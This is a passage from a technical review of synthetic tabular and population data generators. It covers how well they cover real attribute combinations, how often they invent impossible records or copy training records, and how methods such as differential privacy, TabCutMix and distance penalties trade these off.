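All four generative models cover far more of the population than resampling does, but 19% to 28% of their rows have combinations that nobody in the survey has. The autoencoder again invents more than the WGAN. It generated 355,277 combinations, so at least 91,000 of them must be absent from the survey.

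Kim and Bansal chose their models' settings by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A planner with only the 5% sample couldn't do that, so these results may be somewhat optimistic. The diffusion model used default settings, which makes its lead more impressive. But its developers took the other models' results from Kim and Bansal instead of rerunning those models, and they drew their own 5% sample.

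Even a perfect generator would not reach 100% on either measure. Its output and the survey would be two samples of the same size from one distribution, and each would contain some rare combinations that the other lacked. Precision and recall would therefore be equal on average. If 100,000 of the survey's combinations belonged to one person each, the missing mass would be about 9%, and a perfect generator would score about 91% on both measures. The diffusion model's scores may therefore be closer to the best possible result than they appear. The autoencoder's recall is nine points higher than its precision, a sign that it spreads probability too widely.

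Recall also depends on how many rows the model generates, because each row is another chance to produce a missing combination. When Kim and Bansal generated twice as many people as the training sample had, the WGAN had higher recall than the autoencoder, but at twenty times the sample size the autoencoder had higher recall. Recall figures from different studies are comparable only if the outputs are similarly large relative to the population.

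Checking columns one at a time would miss most invented combinations. The Bayesian network reproduced the distributions of single columns better than any of the neural networks that Kim and Bansal tested, yet more than a quarter of its rows had combinations absent from the survey.

### Counting new combinations and their frequencies

Recall includes people whose combinations were already in the training sample, so high recall doesn't show how much a model has generalised. Abbasi and colleagues therefore measure novelty, which is the share of the combinations missing from the training sample that the model generates. Their Montreal survey contains 4,282 combinations, and a 1% sample had 628 of them. Their basic WGAN generated 60% of the other 3,654, which are the sampling zeros.

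Plain novelty gives full credit for a single appearance. A count-aware version also compares frequencies. If n(c) people in the survey and m(c) people in the output have combination c, it is

count-aware novelty = Σ min(n(c), m(c)) / Σ n(c),

where both sums run over the missing combinations. Suppose ten people share one missing combination and two share another, and the model generates the first once and the second five times. Novelty is 100%, but count-aware novelty is only (1 + 2)/12, or 25%. The basic WGAN's score fell from 60% to 48% when counts mattered.

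The same distinction can change the ranking of models. Abbasi and colleagues trained two variants of the WGAN with different penalties for lack of variety. One generated 74% of all the survey's combinations and the other 68%, but both scored 68.4% on the count-aware measure. The first variant produced more of the combinations without matching their frequencies any better.

Chance keeps the count-aware score below 100% even for a perfect generator. Two independent samples from the same population would score about 48% on combinations that have one holder on average, and about 82% on combinations that have ten. A low score on very rare combinations therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has their frequencies wrong. It would help to publish the score of a second real sample alongside the model's.

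How much a model seems to invent wrongly also depends heavily on whether one counts rows or distinct combinations. About 90% of the basic WGAN's rows had a combination from the survey, but about 3,620 of the 6,351 distinct combinations it generated (57%) were not in the survey. Most of these must have appeared in only a few rows each. A planner simulating traffic may care mostly about the share of rows, while someone looking for errors in the model has all 3,620 or so combinations to examine.

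These measures have the same limit as precision. Abbasi and colleagues call a combination feasible only if at least one person in their survey has it, and the survey covers about 4% of the region's population.

### Rules written by experts

A rule can identify impossible combinations without counting people. Garrido and colleagues give the examples of small children with driving licences and unemployed people who travel to work. One rule can exclude many cells. In the patient table, "no pilots under 15" excludes six of the 54 cells, one for each combination of sex and diagnosis, and it would exclude many more if the table had more columns.

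Writing enough rules is difficult. Garrido and colleagues warn that listing the impossible combinations may not be feasible for tables with many attributes. The 13 attributes in the Korean survey have 70 categories in total, which makes 2,160 pairs of values from different attributes. An expert could review those in a few days. But some combinations are impossible even though every pair of values in them is possible. For example, a two-person household can include a child or a couple, and a couple can live with their child, but a two-person household can't contain a couple and their child. The Korean attributes have 39,122 combinations of three values and nearly 200 million combinations of all 13.

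Comparing a model's output with a survey can therefore underestimate the share of possible records, because it counts every combination missing from the survey as impossible. Checking the output against rules can overestimate that share, because it accepts every combination that no rule forbids. If the survey has no errors and the rules are correct, the true share lies between the two results. This range can be wide. For the model of the ten patients, only 44% of the output matches the file, while 96% passes the rule against pilots under 15, which doesn't catch the boy clerks. The true share is 88%.

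### What absence from the data can prove

One accurate record proves that a combination is possible, but a combination can be possible even if no record contains it. If it is missing from a random sample of n people, we can be 95% confident only that its frequency is below about 3/n. For the Korean survey, that limit is 2.8 per million, so as many as 140 people in a country of 50 million could share a combination that none of the 1,066,319 respondents has. A larger survey would lower the limit, but not to zero.

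Generating more rows doesn't show whether an invented combination is valid. A model may produce a combination a thousand times because it has learned a real pattern or because it has missed a rule. Novelty scores and precision depend on the same survey.

A complete and accurate census would show whether anyone has a given combination of attributes now, but not whether anyone ever will. In a real census, a single miscoded form could also add a four-year-old pilot to the data. Ruling out a combination permanently requires a reason it can't occur, such as a law or the meaning of the categories.

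## Methods that reduce copying and the implausible records they can add

A generator that copies less must assign the freed probability to other attribute combinations, and some of it usually goes to combinations that nobody has. A method can also improve some measures of copying by adding such combinations without removing any copies.

### Giving empty cells a small chance

The Poisson models of Jackson and colleagues can do this by giving each empty cell a small mean, α, while each filled cell keeps its real count as its mean. Take the earlier file of 1,000 people, with 200 singletons and 60 pairs, and suppose it also has 50,000 empty cells. A Poisson draw with mean m has probability m × e^(−m) of equaling one, and multiplying this by the number of cells gives the expected number of artificial uniques from each source. The table leaves out cells with three or more people, which would add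 at most 34.

| Source of the artificial uniques | α = 0 | α = 0.002 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 singletons | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 60 pairs | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 50,000 empty cells | 0 | 100 | 980 |
| Share that comes from singletons | 82% | 39% | 7% |

The share falls from 82% to 39% although no copy has disappeared. Nearly all of the 74 are real copies, because without the person's record the combination would appear exactly once in only 0.2% of releases, compared with 37% with it. The count of 74 excludes another 53 singletons that reappear more than once.

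With α = 0, at least one real person has the combination in every filled cell, while with α = 0.002 about half of the unusual rows match nobody in the file. As in the earlier school example, these invented rows don't protect a particular person from a search. The female pilot's combination is still 316 times as likely to appear if she is in the file as if she isn't.

A model of this file should invent some combinations, because Good's estimator puts the missing mass, the total probability of combinations absent from the file, at 20%. Setting α = 0.005 would give about that share of the output to unseen combinations. But α gives every empty cell the same probability, whether it represents working-age female pilots or pilots who are boys. If 2,000 of the 50,000 empty cells were possible, 96% of the invented rows would describe people who can't exist. Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping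 structural zeros, the impossible combinations, at zero, which requires someone to list them.

In their school data, raising α from 0 to 0.02 lowered the share of artificial uniques that were also unique in the original from 69% to 35%, again with almost no reduction in copies. The change added about 63,000 pupils to more than eight million. Jackson and colleagues also fitted a log-linear model, which describes how much more or less common combinations are than the separate attributes would suggest, to ethnicity, age and language. With α = 0, the estimates differed from the original ones by −1.7% on average, leaving out the most extreme tenth at each end. The average difference was −23.5% with α = 0.005, which adds only 0.2% more pupils, and −37.1% with α = 0.02. These differences are large because even a few invented pupils greatly change the relative size of a group that has hardly any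 real ones.

A second parameter, σ, makes the counts vary more. For a cell with f people, the negative binomial distribution has the same mean as the Poisson, but its variance is f + σf² instead of f. The expected numbers for the 200 singletons are as follows.

| σ | Singletons that reappear | Singletons that reappear exactly once | Artificial rows with a singleton's combination |
|---|---|---|---|
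| 0 (Poisson) | 126 | 74 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 | 43 | 14 | 200 |

Raising σ exposes fewer people, but the number of copied rows stays the same because the mean doesn't change. At σ = 10, a combination that reappears does so in 4.7 rows on average, so a count of replicated uniques exaggerates the improvement. A large σ also badly distorts estimates. In the school data, the confidence intervals of a typical estimate from the original and artificial tables no longer overlapped when σ was 10.

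### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy limits the influence of each record directly. A random procedure that turns a dataset into a release is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible releases,

P(release in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(release in S | D′).

To apply this to copying, let S be all releases that contain the combination of the female pilot over 65 with diabetes. Let D be the file with her record and D′ the file without it. Then

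P(her combination appears | D) ≤ e^ε × P(her combination appears | D′).

| ε | Largest factor by which her record can raise the chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 22,026 |

The same inequality holds for a release of a single row, so van den Burg and Williams's leave-one-out score can't exceed ε. At ε = 1, at least 37% of the matches with her combination would have occurred without her record. The limit also covers partial copies and every other trace of the record, because S can be any set of releases. But it applies to one record at a time, so the factor for a patient with two rows can be as large as e^(2ε), or 7.4 at ε = 1.

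The definition of differential privacy also explains why private generators produce combinations that nobody in the data has. If a combination had no chance of appearing without a particular person's record, the definition would give it no chance of appearing with that record either. A private generator that can output a combination when one person has it must therefore be able to output it when nobody has it.

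Under differential privacy, a generator that is likely to reproduce one person's unique combination must also invent many combinations. Suppose that a release based on the 1,000 people contains, on average, 250 combinations that nobody in the file has. Over 50,000 empty cells, that is a chance of 0.5% per cell. Now suppose that a new patient joins the file with a combination from a randomly chosen empty cell. At ε = 1, that combination can appear with a probability of at most 2.7 × 0.5%, or 1.4%. In the Poisson model with α = 0, the probability would be 63%. To reach 63% at ε = 1, a generator would have to fill each empty cell with a probability of at least 23%, which means about 11,600 invented combinations for 1,000 real people.

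Any private generator has to either leave out most combinations that appear in only one record or produce a great many that nobody has. Excluding impossible combinations by a rule fixed in advance eases this tradeoff, because the rule doesn't depend on anyone's record.

### What the noise does to real tables

In *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data*, Raab (2022) added two private methods to the synthpop package and tested them on ten datasets. One method adds Laplace noise to the count of every possible combination of attribute values. The noise is as likely to be negative as positive and has an average size of 1/ε. The method then sets negative counts to zero, rescales the rest into probabilities and draws artificial records from them.

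Removing the negative counts causes much of the damage, because half of the empty cells end up with a positive count and no negative counts remain to offset them. One of Raab's datasets uses seven columns from the Polish survey of 5,000 people, which produce 77,760 cells, 98% of them empty. At ε = 1, the noise gives these empty cells a total weight of about 38,000, against roughly 5,000 for the real people, so nearly nine in ten artificial rows would have invented combinations. Even at ε = 10, where the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless, the share would be over 40%. Raab found that this method reduced replicated uniques but produced no usable data for any of the ten datasets.

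The other method adds noise to a separate table for each pair of columns. These tables have far fewer cells and much larger counts than a table of full combinations. An algorithm called iterative proportional fitting then finds probabilities for the full combinations that agree with the noisy tables. Since each person appears in every table, the privacy budget is split among them. Seven columns have 21 pairs, so the noise in each cell is 21 times as large as it would be for a single table.

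Raab scored the quality of the artificial data by how far its two-column tables are from the real ones. The score is about 1 for a correct model, and Raab considers data useful below 10 and generally usable below 30. The results for the seven Polish columns, on which 36% of people are unique, are averages over ten releases.

| Method | Share of original uniques replicated | Score for pairs of columns |
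|---|---|---|
| Full table, no noise | 37% | 1.0 |
| Pairs of columns, no noise | 18% | 1.0 |
| Pairs of columns, ε = 10 | 19% | 1.6 |
| Pairs of columns, ε = 2 | 15% | 5.9 |
| Pairs of columns, ε = 1 | 10% | 15 |
| Pairs of columns, ε = 0.5 | 2% | 32 |
| Pairs of columns, ε = 0.1 | 0.05% | 172 |

Using pairs of columns halves the number of replicated uniques before any noise is added. Noise then reduces them substantially only at values of ε where quality also deteriorates. At ε = 0.1, the artificial data lost the relationships between columns found in the original. The noise pulls all the counts in a table towards the same value, so the count for boy pilots moves closer to the count for working-age pilots.

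In another of Raab's datasets, however, with over a million Americans and more than three million cells, noise barely reduced the share of uniques replicated, from 22% without noise to 21% at ε = 1. Most of these matches are probably coincidental, because the model uses only the tables for pairs of columns, and one person in a million records barely changes those tables. The result therefore doesn't mean that the guarantee failed, and replicated uniques are a poor measure of what differential privacy achieves in such a file.

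Leaving out relationships among three columns often did more damage than the noise. In the same American data, the score for the worst three-column table was 82 both without noise and at ε = 1. The largest omitted relationships involved age, sex, and either marital status or whether someone lived in group quarters. A generator that models only pairs of columns can't reproduce these relationships, so it gives some groups too many married people and others too few.

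Raab also tried large values of α instead of privacy noise, which reduced replicated uniques somewhat but greatly damaged quality. In the file of 1,000 people, if the output must also have 1,000 rows, α = 0.02 fills half of them with invented people from empty cells. Copying falls only because these rows displace others, which lowers the expected count for each singleton to 0.5. About 61 singletons then reappear exactly once, instead of 74.

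### Extra protection for unusual people

The factor e^ε is a worst-case limit. Most people's records change the output by much less, but an outlier's may come close to the limit. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives unusual records less weight.

Their method spends a small part of the privacy budget on noisy counts of how common each value is. A record with several rare values gets a high risk score, and a high score means a lower weight. The generator then learns from weighted averages with Gaussian noise. If wᵢ is the weight of record i, its own privacy limit is

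εᵢ ≤ ε(scoring) + wᵢ × ε(synthesis).

The limit may also fail with a small probability δ. Suppose the total budget is ε = 1, with 0.1 for scoring and 0.9 for synthesis. An outlier with a weight of 0.25 then has a limit of 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9, or about 0.33. That record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to 1.4, compared with 2.7 for an ordinary record. The noise is the same for all records.

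The improvement in experiments was much smaller. Asiaee and colleagues simulated 6,000 records, including 120 outliers with categories that nobody else had, and tested how well an attacker could detect the most isolated tenth of the people. At ε = 4, the attacker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Assigning the same weights to random people helped less. On real data, the method gave modest improvements for breast cancer records at higher values of ε, but no consistent improvement for the Adult census records or a German credit dataset.

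Asiaee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the attack uses the statistics that the weights control. A score based on single columns would miss a person whose value in each column is common but whose combination of values is rare, such as a female pilot over 65 in a file with many women over 65 and many pilots.

Asiaee and colleagues' generator chooses the value of one target column and then draws the other columns independently, so it could reproduce an outlier's full combination only by chance. The experiments therefore concern exposure and don't show how much the weights would reduce copying in a generator that copies. Lower weights also make the output less faithful to small groups. Asiaee and colleagues warn that the people in these groups may be marginalised, and recommend reporting quality for each subgroup.

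### Swapping values between people

A data holder can also add mixed records to the training data, using a method such as TabCutMix, from Fang and colleagues. TabCutMix picks two records of the same class, which are records with the same value in a chosen target column, and takes each other value from one of the two at random. The probability λ of taking a value from the first record is itself random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.

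In the ten-patient file, suppose diagnosis is the target column and the two records being mixed are a boy with asthma and a male clerk with asthma. The mixed record takes its age from the boy and its occupation from the clerk with probability λ(1 − λ), which averages 1/6. The result is a record of a boy who works as a clerk, and the generator trains on it as if it were real.

TabCutMixPlus tries to prevent implausible combinations by measuring how strongly the columns are related, grouping closely related ones and swapping each group as a unit. If age and occupation are in the same group, a swap won't give a boy an adult's occupation while leaving his age unchanged.

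Fang and colleagues tested both methods with several diffusion models. The next table shows the share of outputs that count as memorised under their distance rule, followed by β-recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety the outputs cover.

| Data and model | No swapping | TabCutMix | TabCutMixPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, TabSyn | 20.1% / 46.8% | 16.9% / 40.7% | 17.6% / 44.5% |
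| Default, TabDDPM | 19.3% / 44.4% | 16.8% / 38.7% | 18.0% / 41.9% |
| Adult, TabSyn | 29.3% / 48.0% | 27.0% / 45.0% | 26.0% / 43.2% |
| Adult, TabDDPM | 31.0% / 51.5% | 27.6% / 47.4% | 26.1% / 43.5% |
| Shoppers, TabSyn | 27.7% / 47.8% | 25.4% / 46.0% | 25.9% / 46.5% |
| Shoppers, TabDDPM | 31.4% / 52.6% | 25.6% / 50.1% | 28.5% / 52.3% |

For TabSyn on the credit-card data (Default), TabCutMix reduced copying from 20.11% to 16.86%. TabCutMixPlus reduced it to 17.60% but kept more of the coverage. On the census data (Adult), TabCutMixPlus reduced copying more and lost more coverage. In all six rows, the method with less copying also had lower coverage. The two methods may therefore differ mainly in where they fall on the same trade-off between copying and coverage.

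Fang and colleagues also tested for out-of-distribution records, which don't fit the pattern of the real data, and found that TabCutMixPlus did significantly better than TabCutMix. This result would be expected if swapping related columns separately creates implausible records. But the tests measure similarity to real records, which doesn't establish whether a combination is possible.

The reduction in copying may be mostly dilution, because the original records stay in the training data. In the results above, there were 30% as many mixed records as originals, so the originals made up 77% of the training data. If copying fell in proportion, TabSyn's copying rate on the credit-card data would drop from 20.1% to 15.5%, but Fang and colleagues measured 16.9%. With as many mixed records as originals, the expected rate would be 10%, but the measured rate was 15.3%.

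A mixed record also consists entirely of fragments of two real ones, so a generator that copies it reproduces part of each person's record. The output may be too far from both for the distance rule to count it as a copy. Even the copies that the rule detects may change less than the measure suggests. In an example from Fang and colleagues, TabSyn had almost reproduced the record of the divorced 47-year-old saleswoman. After training with TabCutMix, the generated record shown beside hers described a 36-year-old woman from Germany who worked 60 hours a week, but it still matched the real record in 11 of 15 columns.

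### Training on noised records

*Does Generation Require Memorization?* proposes a different change to the training data, based on a method called Ambient Diffusion. The paper argues on theoretical grounds that a diffusion model needs to memorise only when little noise is left to remove, which is when it fills in fine details. The model therefore does not need clean training records at high noise levels.

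The method adds noise of size σₙ to each record once and keeps the result. For noise levels above σₙ, the network trains only on these noised versions. For lower levels, it trains on the clean records as usual. Although the network never sees a clean record at the high levels, it can still learn to estimate one. If y is the stored noised version and z a still noisier version with total noise σ, the best estimate of the clean record x is

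estimate of x = (estimate of y − r × z) / (1 − r), where r = σₙ²/σ².

With σₙ = 1 and σ = 2, r is 1/4. If z is 4 and the network estimates y as 2.5, the estimate of x is (2.5 − 1)/0.75, or 2. Over a large population, this method gives the same answer as training on clean records. With few records, a network that fits its task perfectly at high noise can learn the positions of the noised versions but not of the clean records.

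In experiments on images, the method reduced copying significantly without lowering image quality. Copying can still occur because the method uses the clean records again at low noise, and an output that is already close to one of them can be drawn toward it. For tables, the noise would have to be strong enough to hide a person's categories, and the output might then begin as a mix of two people's records. Such a mix could produce a plausible new face in an image, but in a table it could produce an implausible record, such as a boy who works as a pilot.

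### Removing the most-copied records

Models copy some training records more often than others. In *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the one-third rule to count how many of TabDDPM's outputs were near-copies of each training record. Most records had few near-copies, while a small group had many. They then removed the most-copied records from the Adult data, retrained the model and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Without removals, 31.3% of outputs counted as memorised.

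| Share of records removed | Memorised after random removal | Memorised after removing the most-copied |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.8% | 26.1% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 19.4% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 19.9% |

Removing the most-copied 10% of records reduced copying by 38.24%, compared with 15.90% for random removal. Random removal increased copying slightly at 5%, reduced it a lot at 10% and reduced it less at 20%. The only obvious explanation for that pattern is variation between training runs, so the exact figures are less reliable than they look. But targeted removal was better by six to eight percentage points each time. Removing 20% helped no more than removing 10%, perhaps because the model copied other records instead.

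For example, two of the ten patients are women over 65, one a pilot and one without an occupation. If the hospital removes the pilot's record, the model can't copy it, but the other woman's record becomes the only source for every artificial woman over 65.

These counts don't show whether the removed records were rare. The one-third rule flags copies of isolated people more readily, which suggests that the removed records had few close neighbours. But if a record is so isolated that the model rarely generates anything near it, it would also have few near-copies. The most-copied records may therefore be moderately unusual ones close to where the model generates many rows. Comparing each record's count with the number of people who share or nearly share its combination would test this.

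Counting near-copies of every record requires a fully trained model. DynamicCut, the method that Fang and colleagues recommend, instead ranks records by how strongly the model copies them early in training, removes the top 10% and retrains the model. They found that the most-copied records first appeared slightly earlier than others, and that the model more often stopped copying them and then started again. A record with more near-copies has more chances to appear early and to disappear, which could partly explain both patterns.

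DynamicCut reduced TabDDPM's copying by only 3.3% on the credit-card data, 6.7% on the shopping data and 13.6% on the census data. The census reduction is no better than the 15.9% from removing a random tenth of the records, although the two figures come from separate experiments. Coverage on the census data also fell, from 51.5% to 45.5%. DynamicCut reduced CTGAN's copying of the census data by 23%. Combining DynamicCut with TabCutMix reduced TabDDPM's copying by 15% to 23%.

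Ranking records by how strongly one model copied them also helped reduce copying by other models. When Fang and colleagues removed the records that TabDDPM had copied most strongly and applied TabCutMix, copying by CTGAN fell by 9% on the census data. It fell by 24% when they used CTGAN's own ranking. This suggests that whether a record is copied depends partly on where it lies among the other records and partly on the model.

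Removing records from the training data does not itself create implausible combinations, but it makes the generator less likely to produce records like those of some real people. If the removed records are unusual, the training data no longer contains their combinations of attributes, and the generator has less data from which to learn them.

### Deleting copies from the output

The data holder can also delete suspicious rows before publication, without changing the model. Synthpop can remove replicated uniques, but this, like counting them, misses any combination that belongs to only one person in the original data and appears more than once in the output. In the Polish survey, it would leave in about a third of the unique keys that reappeared.

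Deleting only the rows that match a real record on all columns also misses partial copies. Checking fewer columns catches them but deletes more coincidental matches. For the file of 1,000 people, 12% of a faithful generator's rows match singletons, and deleting them would make the output less accurate without preventing any copying.

Deleting rows can also reveal information. Suppose that someone knows the hospital deletes replicated uniques and finds exactly one artificial row with a neighbour's full combination. Either the neighbour was not in the data or another patient shares the combination, because the hospital would otherwise have deleted the row. The deletion breaks differential privacy for every value of ε, because when no other patient shares the combination, it can appear exactly once without the neighbour's record but never with it. A differentially private release therefore loses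 its guarantee if the hospital applies the deletion to it.

Deletion also raises the share of artificial uniques that have invented combinations. In the count model with α = 0.002, the file of 1,000 people produced about 190 artificial uniques, again excluding the larger cells. Deleting the 74 that match singletons leaves 116, and 100 of them have combinations that nobody in the file has.

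## Methods that reduce impossible records and their pull towards the training data

Keeping a generator's output close to real records reduces the number of impossible ones. This can work well for a transport planner, but a model that does it perfectly only repeats its training records. Rules that exclude impossible combinations don't pull the output towards the training data, but someone has to write them, and enforcing them can distort the output in other ways.

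### Two penalties based on distance

Kim and Bansal added two penalties to the training of a WGAN and a variational autoencoder. Both penalties rely on the hypothesis that real combinations missing from the sample are closer to it than impossible ones are. The sample is part of the population, so the rest of the population should be nearby.

They write each row as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per category, and measure the straight-line distance d between lists. Each column where two rows differ produces two mismatched entries, so rows that differ in k columns are √(2k) apart.

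The first penalty is the average distance from each generated row g to its nearest training record x. For a batch of M generated rows, it is

nearest-record penalty = (1/M) Σⱼ minᵢ d(gⱼ, xᵢ).

The second uses the average distance to all N training records, with a minus sign that turns it into a reward:

average-distance term = −(1/NM) Σⱼ Σᵢ d(gⱼ, xᵢ).

Training minimises the model's usual loss plus one or both of two weighted terms. The first term discourages rows that are far from every record. The second term encourages rows that are far from most records, to recover real combinations missing from the sample and uncommon training combinations that the model would otherwise drop.

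The table applies both distances to the ten patients.

| Output | Status | Distance to the nearest patient | Average distance to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, 15–64, clerk, none | three patients have it | 0 | 1.66 |
| F, 65+, pilot, diabetes | one patient has it | 0 | 2.25 |
| M, 0–14, pilot, asthma | impossible | 1.41 | 2.26 |
| F, 15–64, pilot, asthma | possible, but not in the file | 2.00 | 2.13 |

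The hypothesis fails here, because the boy pilot is closer to a real patient than the woman is. Kim and Bansal attribute such exceptions to possible differences between the sample's distribution and the population's, and to the distance ignoring what the categories mean. For example, the step from 55–60 to 60–65 may matter more than other steps between age groups, because people retire around then. They therefore also tried distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a network trained to fill in missing attributes. Even with these distances, an impossible combination can be closer to the sample than a real one.

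The hypothesis generally held in the Korean survey. Among the combinations that the two models invented without penalties, those found in the full survey were generally closer to the training sample, especially for the WGAN. But rarity may explain part of this difference, because the survey also lacks real combinations that very few people have.

### Higher precision and fewer kinds of people

The next table adds the penalised models to the earlier comparison, with precision and recall again measured against the full survey.

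| Method | Precision | Recall | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100% | 56.4% | about 31,000 |
| Bayesian network | 73.7% | 78.4% | 303,723 |
| WGAN | 79.7% | 80.2% | 279,336 |
| WGAN, nearest-record penalty | 89.0% | 74.7% | 155,586 |
| WGAN, average-distance term | 80.4% | 81.2% | 273,622 |
| Autoencoder | 71.8% | 81.0% | 355,277 |
| Autoencoder, nearest-record penalty | 79.2% | 79.9% | 265,875 |

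The nearest-record penalty reduced the share of invalid rows in the WGAN's output from 20.3% to 11.0%. But the number of distinct combinations fell by 44%, and about 59,000 more respondents had a combination that never appeared in the output. A perfect generator would have about equal precision and recall, as the WGAN did before the penalty. The 14-point gap between them afterwards suggests that the output had become too concentrated. The autoencoder, which had produced too many invented combinations before the penalty, gained about as much precision and lost only one point of recall.

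Measuring distance between embeddings had a milder effect on the WGAN, with 84.6% precision and 77.7% recall. The average-distance term improved both scores by about one percentage point, but weighting it too heavily made both worse. Combining the two penalties didn't give the best overall score for either model.

As Kim and Bansal increased the weight of the nearest-record penalty, precision kept rising and recall kept falling. In the extreme case, the model would generate only combinations from the sample, and its recall could not exceed 56.4%, the recall achieved by resampling.

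### What the nearest-record penalty means for copying

An exact copy of a training record is at distance zero, so the penalty never discourages copying. A model that only resamples training records has a penalty of zero and a precision of 100%. Its output also has the distribution that an adversarial network would ideally reach without any penalty, so neither part of the training objective encourages the model to generate new combinations.

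For any other row, the penalty falls as the row moves closer to one particular person's record. With a straight-line distance, this pull is as strong for a near-copy as for a distant row. Stoian and colleagues list distance to the closest record among the common privacy measures. It is a weak measure, but the penalty is designed to shrink that distance, which makes the privacy score worse.

Adding the average-distance term could put unusual people at particular risk of having their records copied. In the table, the common clerk and the female pilot over 65 both have a nearest-record distance of zero, but the pilot's record is further from all the others, so copying it gets a larger reward. With almost any pair of weights, that copy scores best of the four outputs.

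All this is an inference from the formulas. Kim and Bansal did not measure copying, and their published counts leave a wide range of possibilities. The penalised WGAN generated 155,586 distinct combinations, of which at most about 31,000 can come from the sample, so at least 125,000 of its 1,066,319 rows have invented combinations. Up to 88% of its rows could therefore have a combination from the sample, compared with about 56% for a faithful generator, but the true share may be much lower.

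Researchers could use the Korean survey to test directly how much the penalty increases copying. They could draw two separate 5% samples, train a model on the first, and list the combinations that one person has in one sample and nobody has in the other. On average, the combinations from the two samples should be equally common in the survey, so if the output contained more of those from the first sample, the excess would be due to training on it. Researchers could then compare this excess with and without the penalty.

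### Recent models without a distance penalty

The model in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models* avoids the pull towards the training data because its loss has no term for distance to the sample. It represents each of a person's 13 attribute values as a list of numbers, much as a language model does with words. Training used 1,000 noise levels and 700 passes through 53,506 records.

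The diffusion model has 81.1% precision and 83.8% recall. It produces more invalid rows than the penalised WGAN but represents many more people. Assuming both models generated every combination in the sample, the diffusion model covered 63% of the people whose combination was missing from the sample, and the penalised WGAN covered 42%.

A model with high recall can still copy, because it can generate many real combinations that are absent from its training data and also reproduce singletons too often. The developers did not measure copying, but it would be worth checking after 700 training passes, because copying by diffusion models generally rose during training in Fang and colleagues' experiments on other tables.

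Abbasi and colleagues also use penalties, but theirs compare generated rows with each other rather than with training records. Their WGAN turns a list of random numbers z into a row G(z), and each penalty discourages the model from turning different inputs into similar rows.

- IGP rewards a high ratio ‖G(z₁) − G(z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖, up to a fixed limit.
- LDR rewards a large difference ‖G(z + δ) − G(z)‖ after a small change δ in the input.
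- CLAP adds exp(−‖G(z₁) − G(z₂)‖) to the loss, which is close to 1 when two unrelated inputs give nearly the same row.

They trained each version on 1% of the Montreal survey. The last column of the table is calculated from their other results.

| Penalty | Valid rows | Missing combinations recovered | The same, taking frequencies into account | Distinct invalid combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
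| None | 89.8% | 60.0% | 47.9% | about 3,620 |
| CLAP | 93.5% | 63.7% | 54.8% | about 2,510 |
| IGP | 91.9% | 70.6% | 57.9% | about 3,240 |
| LDR | 93.4% | 67.6% | 54.5% | about 2,400 |

All three penalties improved both validity and coverage, which the nearest-record penalty did not do. It is less clear why rewarding variety should also reduce invalid rows, and some of the two to four percentage point difference may be variation between training runs.

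Abbasi and colleagues did not measure the copying of singletons either. Their scores imply that the basic model generated about 86% of the 628 combinations in the training sample, and that each penalised version generated over 90%. Even a faithful generator would produce nearly all of those combinations, because the output has a hundred times as many rows as the training sample, so these percentages aren't evidence of copying. A test for copying would have to check whether the singletons appear more often than their frequency in the full survey would predict.

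A second model then generates each person's trips for the day, one at a time, with a departure time, purpose and mode of transport. Abbasi and colleagues compared a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with an older design called an LSTM. With the CLAP version of the first model, the Transformer scored 96% for the validity of three-trip sequences of transport modes and recovered 64% of the real sequences missing from the sample. The LSTM had lower validity (85%) but recovered slightly more of the missing sequences (68%).

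A full day of trips also makes a person much easier to recognise. The evaluation covers trip sequences and their consistency with whether a person travelled that day. It doesn't test whether a real person's attributes reappear together with that person's trips.

Another way to avoid impossible people is to start with a model that has already learned something about the world. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* uses a small version of GPT-2, trained further on the Korean sample with the records written as sentences, as in GReaT. GReaT puts the attributes in random order, but this method takes the order from a Bayesian network, so that an attribute usually follows one it depends on. For example, education comes before age, and age before driving licence. Precision was about 95%, compared with about 80% for earlier neural networks, and recall was similar.

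However, the number of training passes affected this model much as the nearest-record penalty affected the WGAN. With more passes, precision rose, but the model relied more on the sample and generated fewer of the real combinations missing from it. Its developers therefore adjust the number of passes to balance precision against the generation of these missing combinations. This is more direct evidence of a pull towards the training data than the other population studies offer, but the measures don't show how often singletons reappear.

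### Discarding rows that break a rule

The same model sometimes writes a value outside the permitted categories. The program then discards the row and draws another. This method, known as rejection, works with any rule that a program can check, such as "nobody under 15 has an occupation".

If a share v of the rows break a rule, rejecting them multiplies the probability of every valid combination by 1/(1 − v). Valid combinations keep their relative frequencies, so rejection doesn't favour those close to training records. Unlike deleting replicated uniques, rejection also preserves a generator's differential privacy if the rules don't depend on anyone's record. Stoian and colleagues describe CuTS, a generator that can combine differentially private training with rules. It penalises rule violations during training and rejects generated rows that still break a rule, but it handles only categorical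 data.

If rules removed half of the invalid rows from Kim and Bansal's basic WGAN, precision would rise from 79.7% to 88.7%, almost the same as with the nearest-record penalty, and recall would not fall. It is uncertain whether anyone could write such rules, because some of those rows have combinations that are merely unlikely, or real but missing from the survey.

Rules don't prevent copying, since accurate records of real people satisfy every correct rule. Rejecting records that break the rules makes copies slightly more common in a file of fixed size. If rejection removes 12% of the output, each remaining combination, including each copied singleton, appears 14% more often.

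Rejection can also remove too many records from the groups that a model handles badly. In the earlier model of the ten patients that ignores the link between age and occupation, boys make up 20% of the output, but more than half of them are impossible pilots and clerks. After these are rejected, boys make up only 9% of the output. Changing their occupation to "none" instead would keep the share at 20%.

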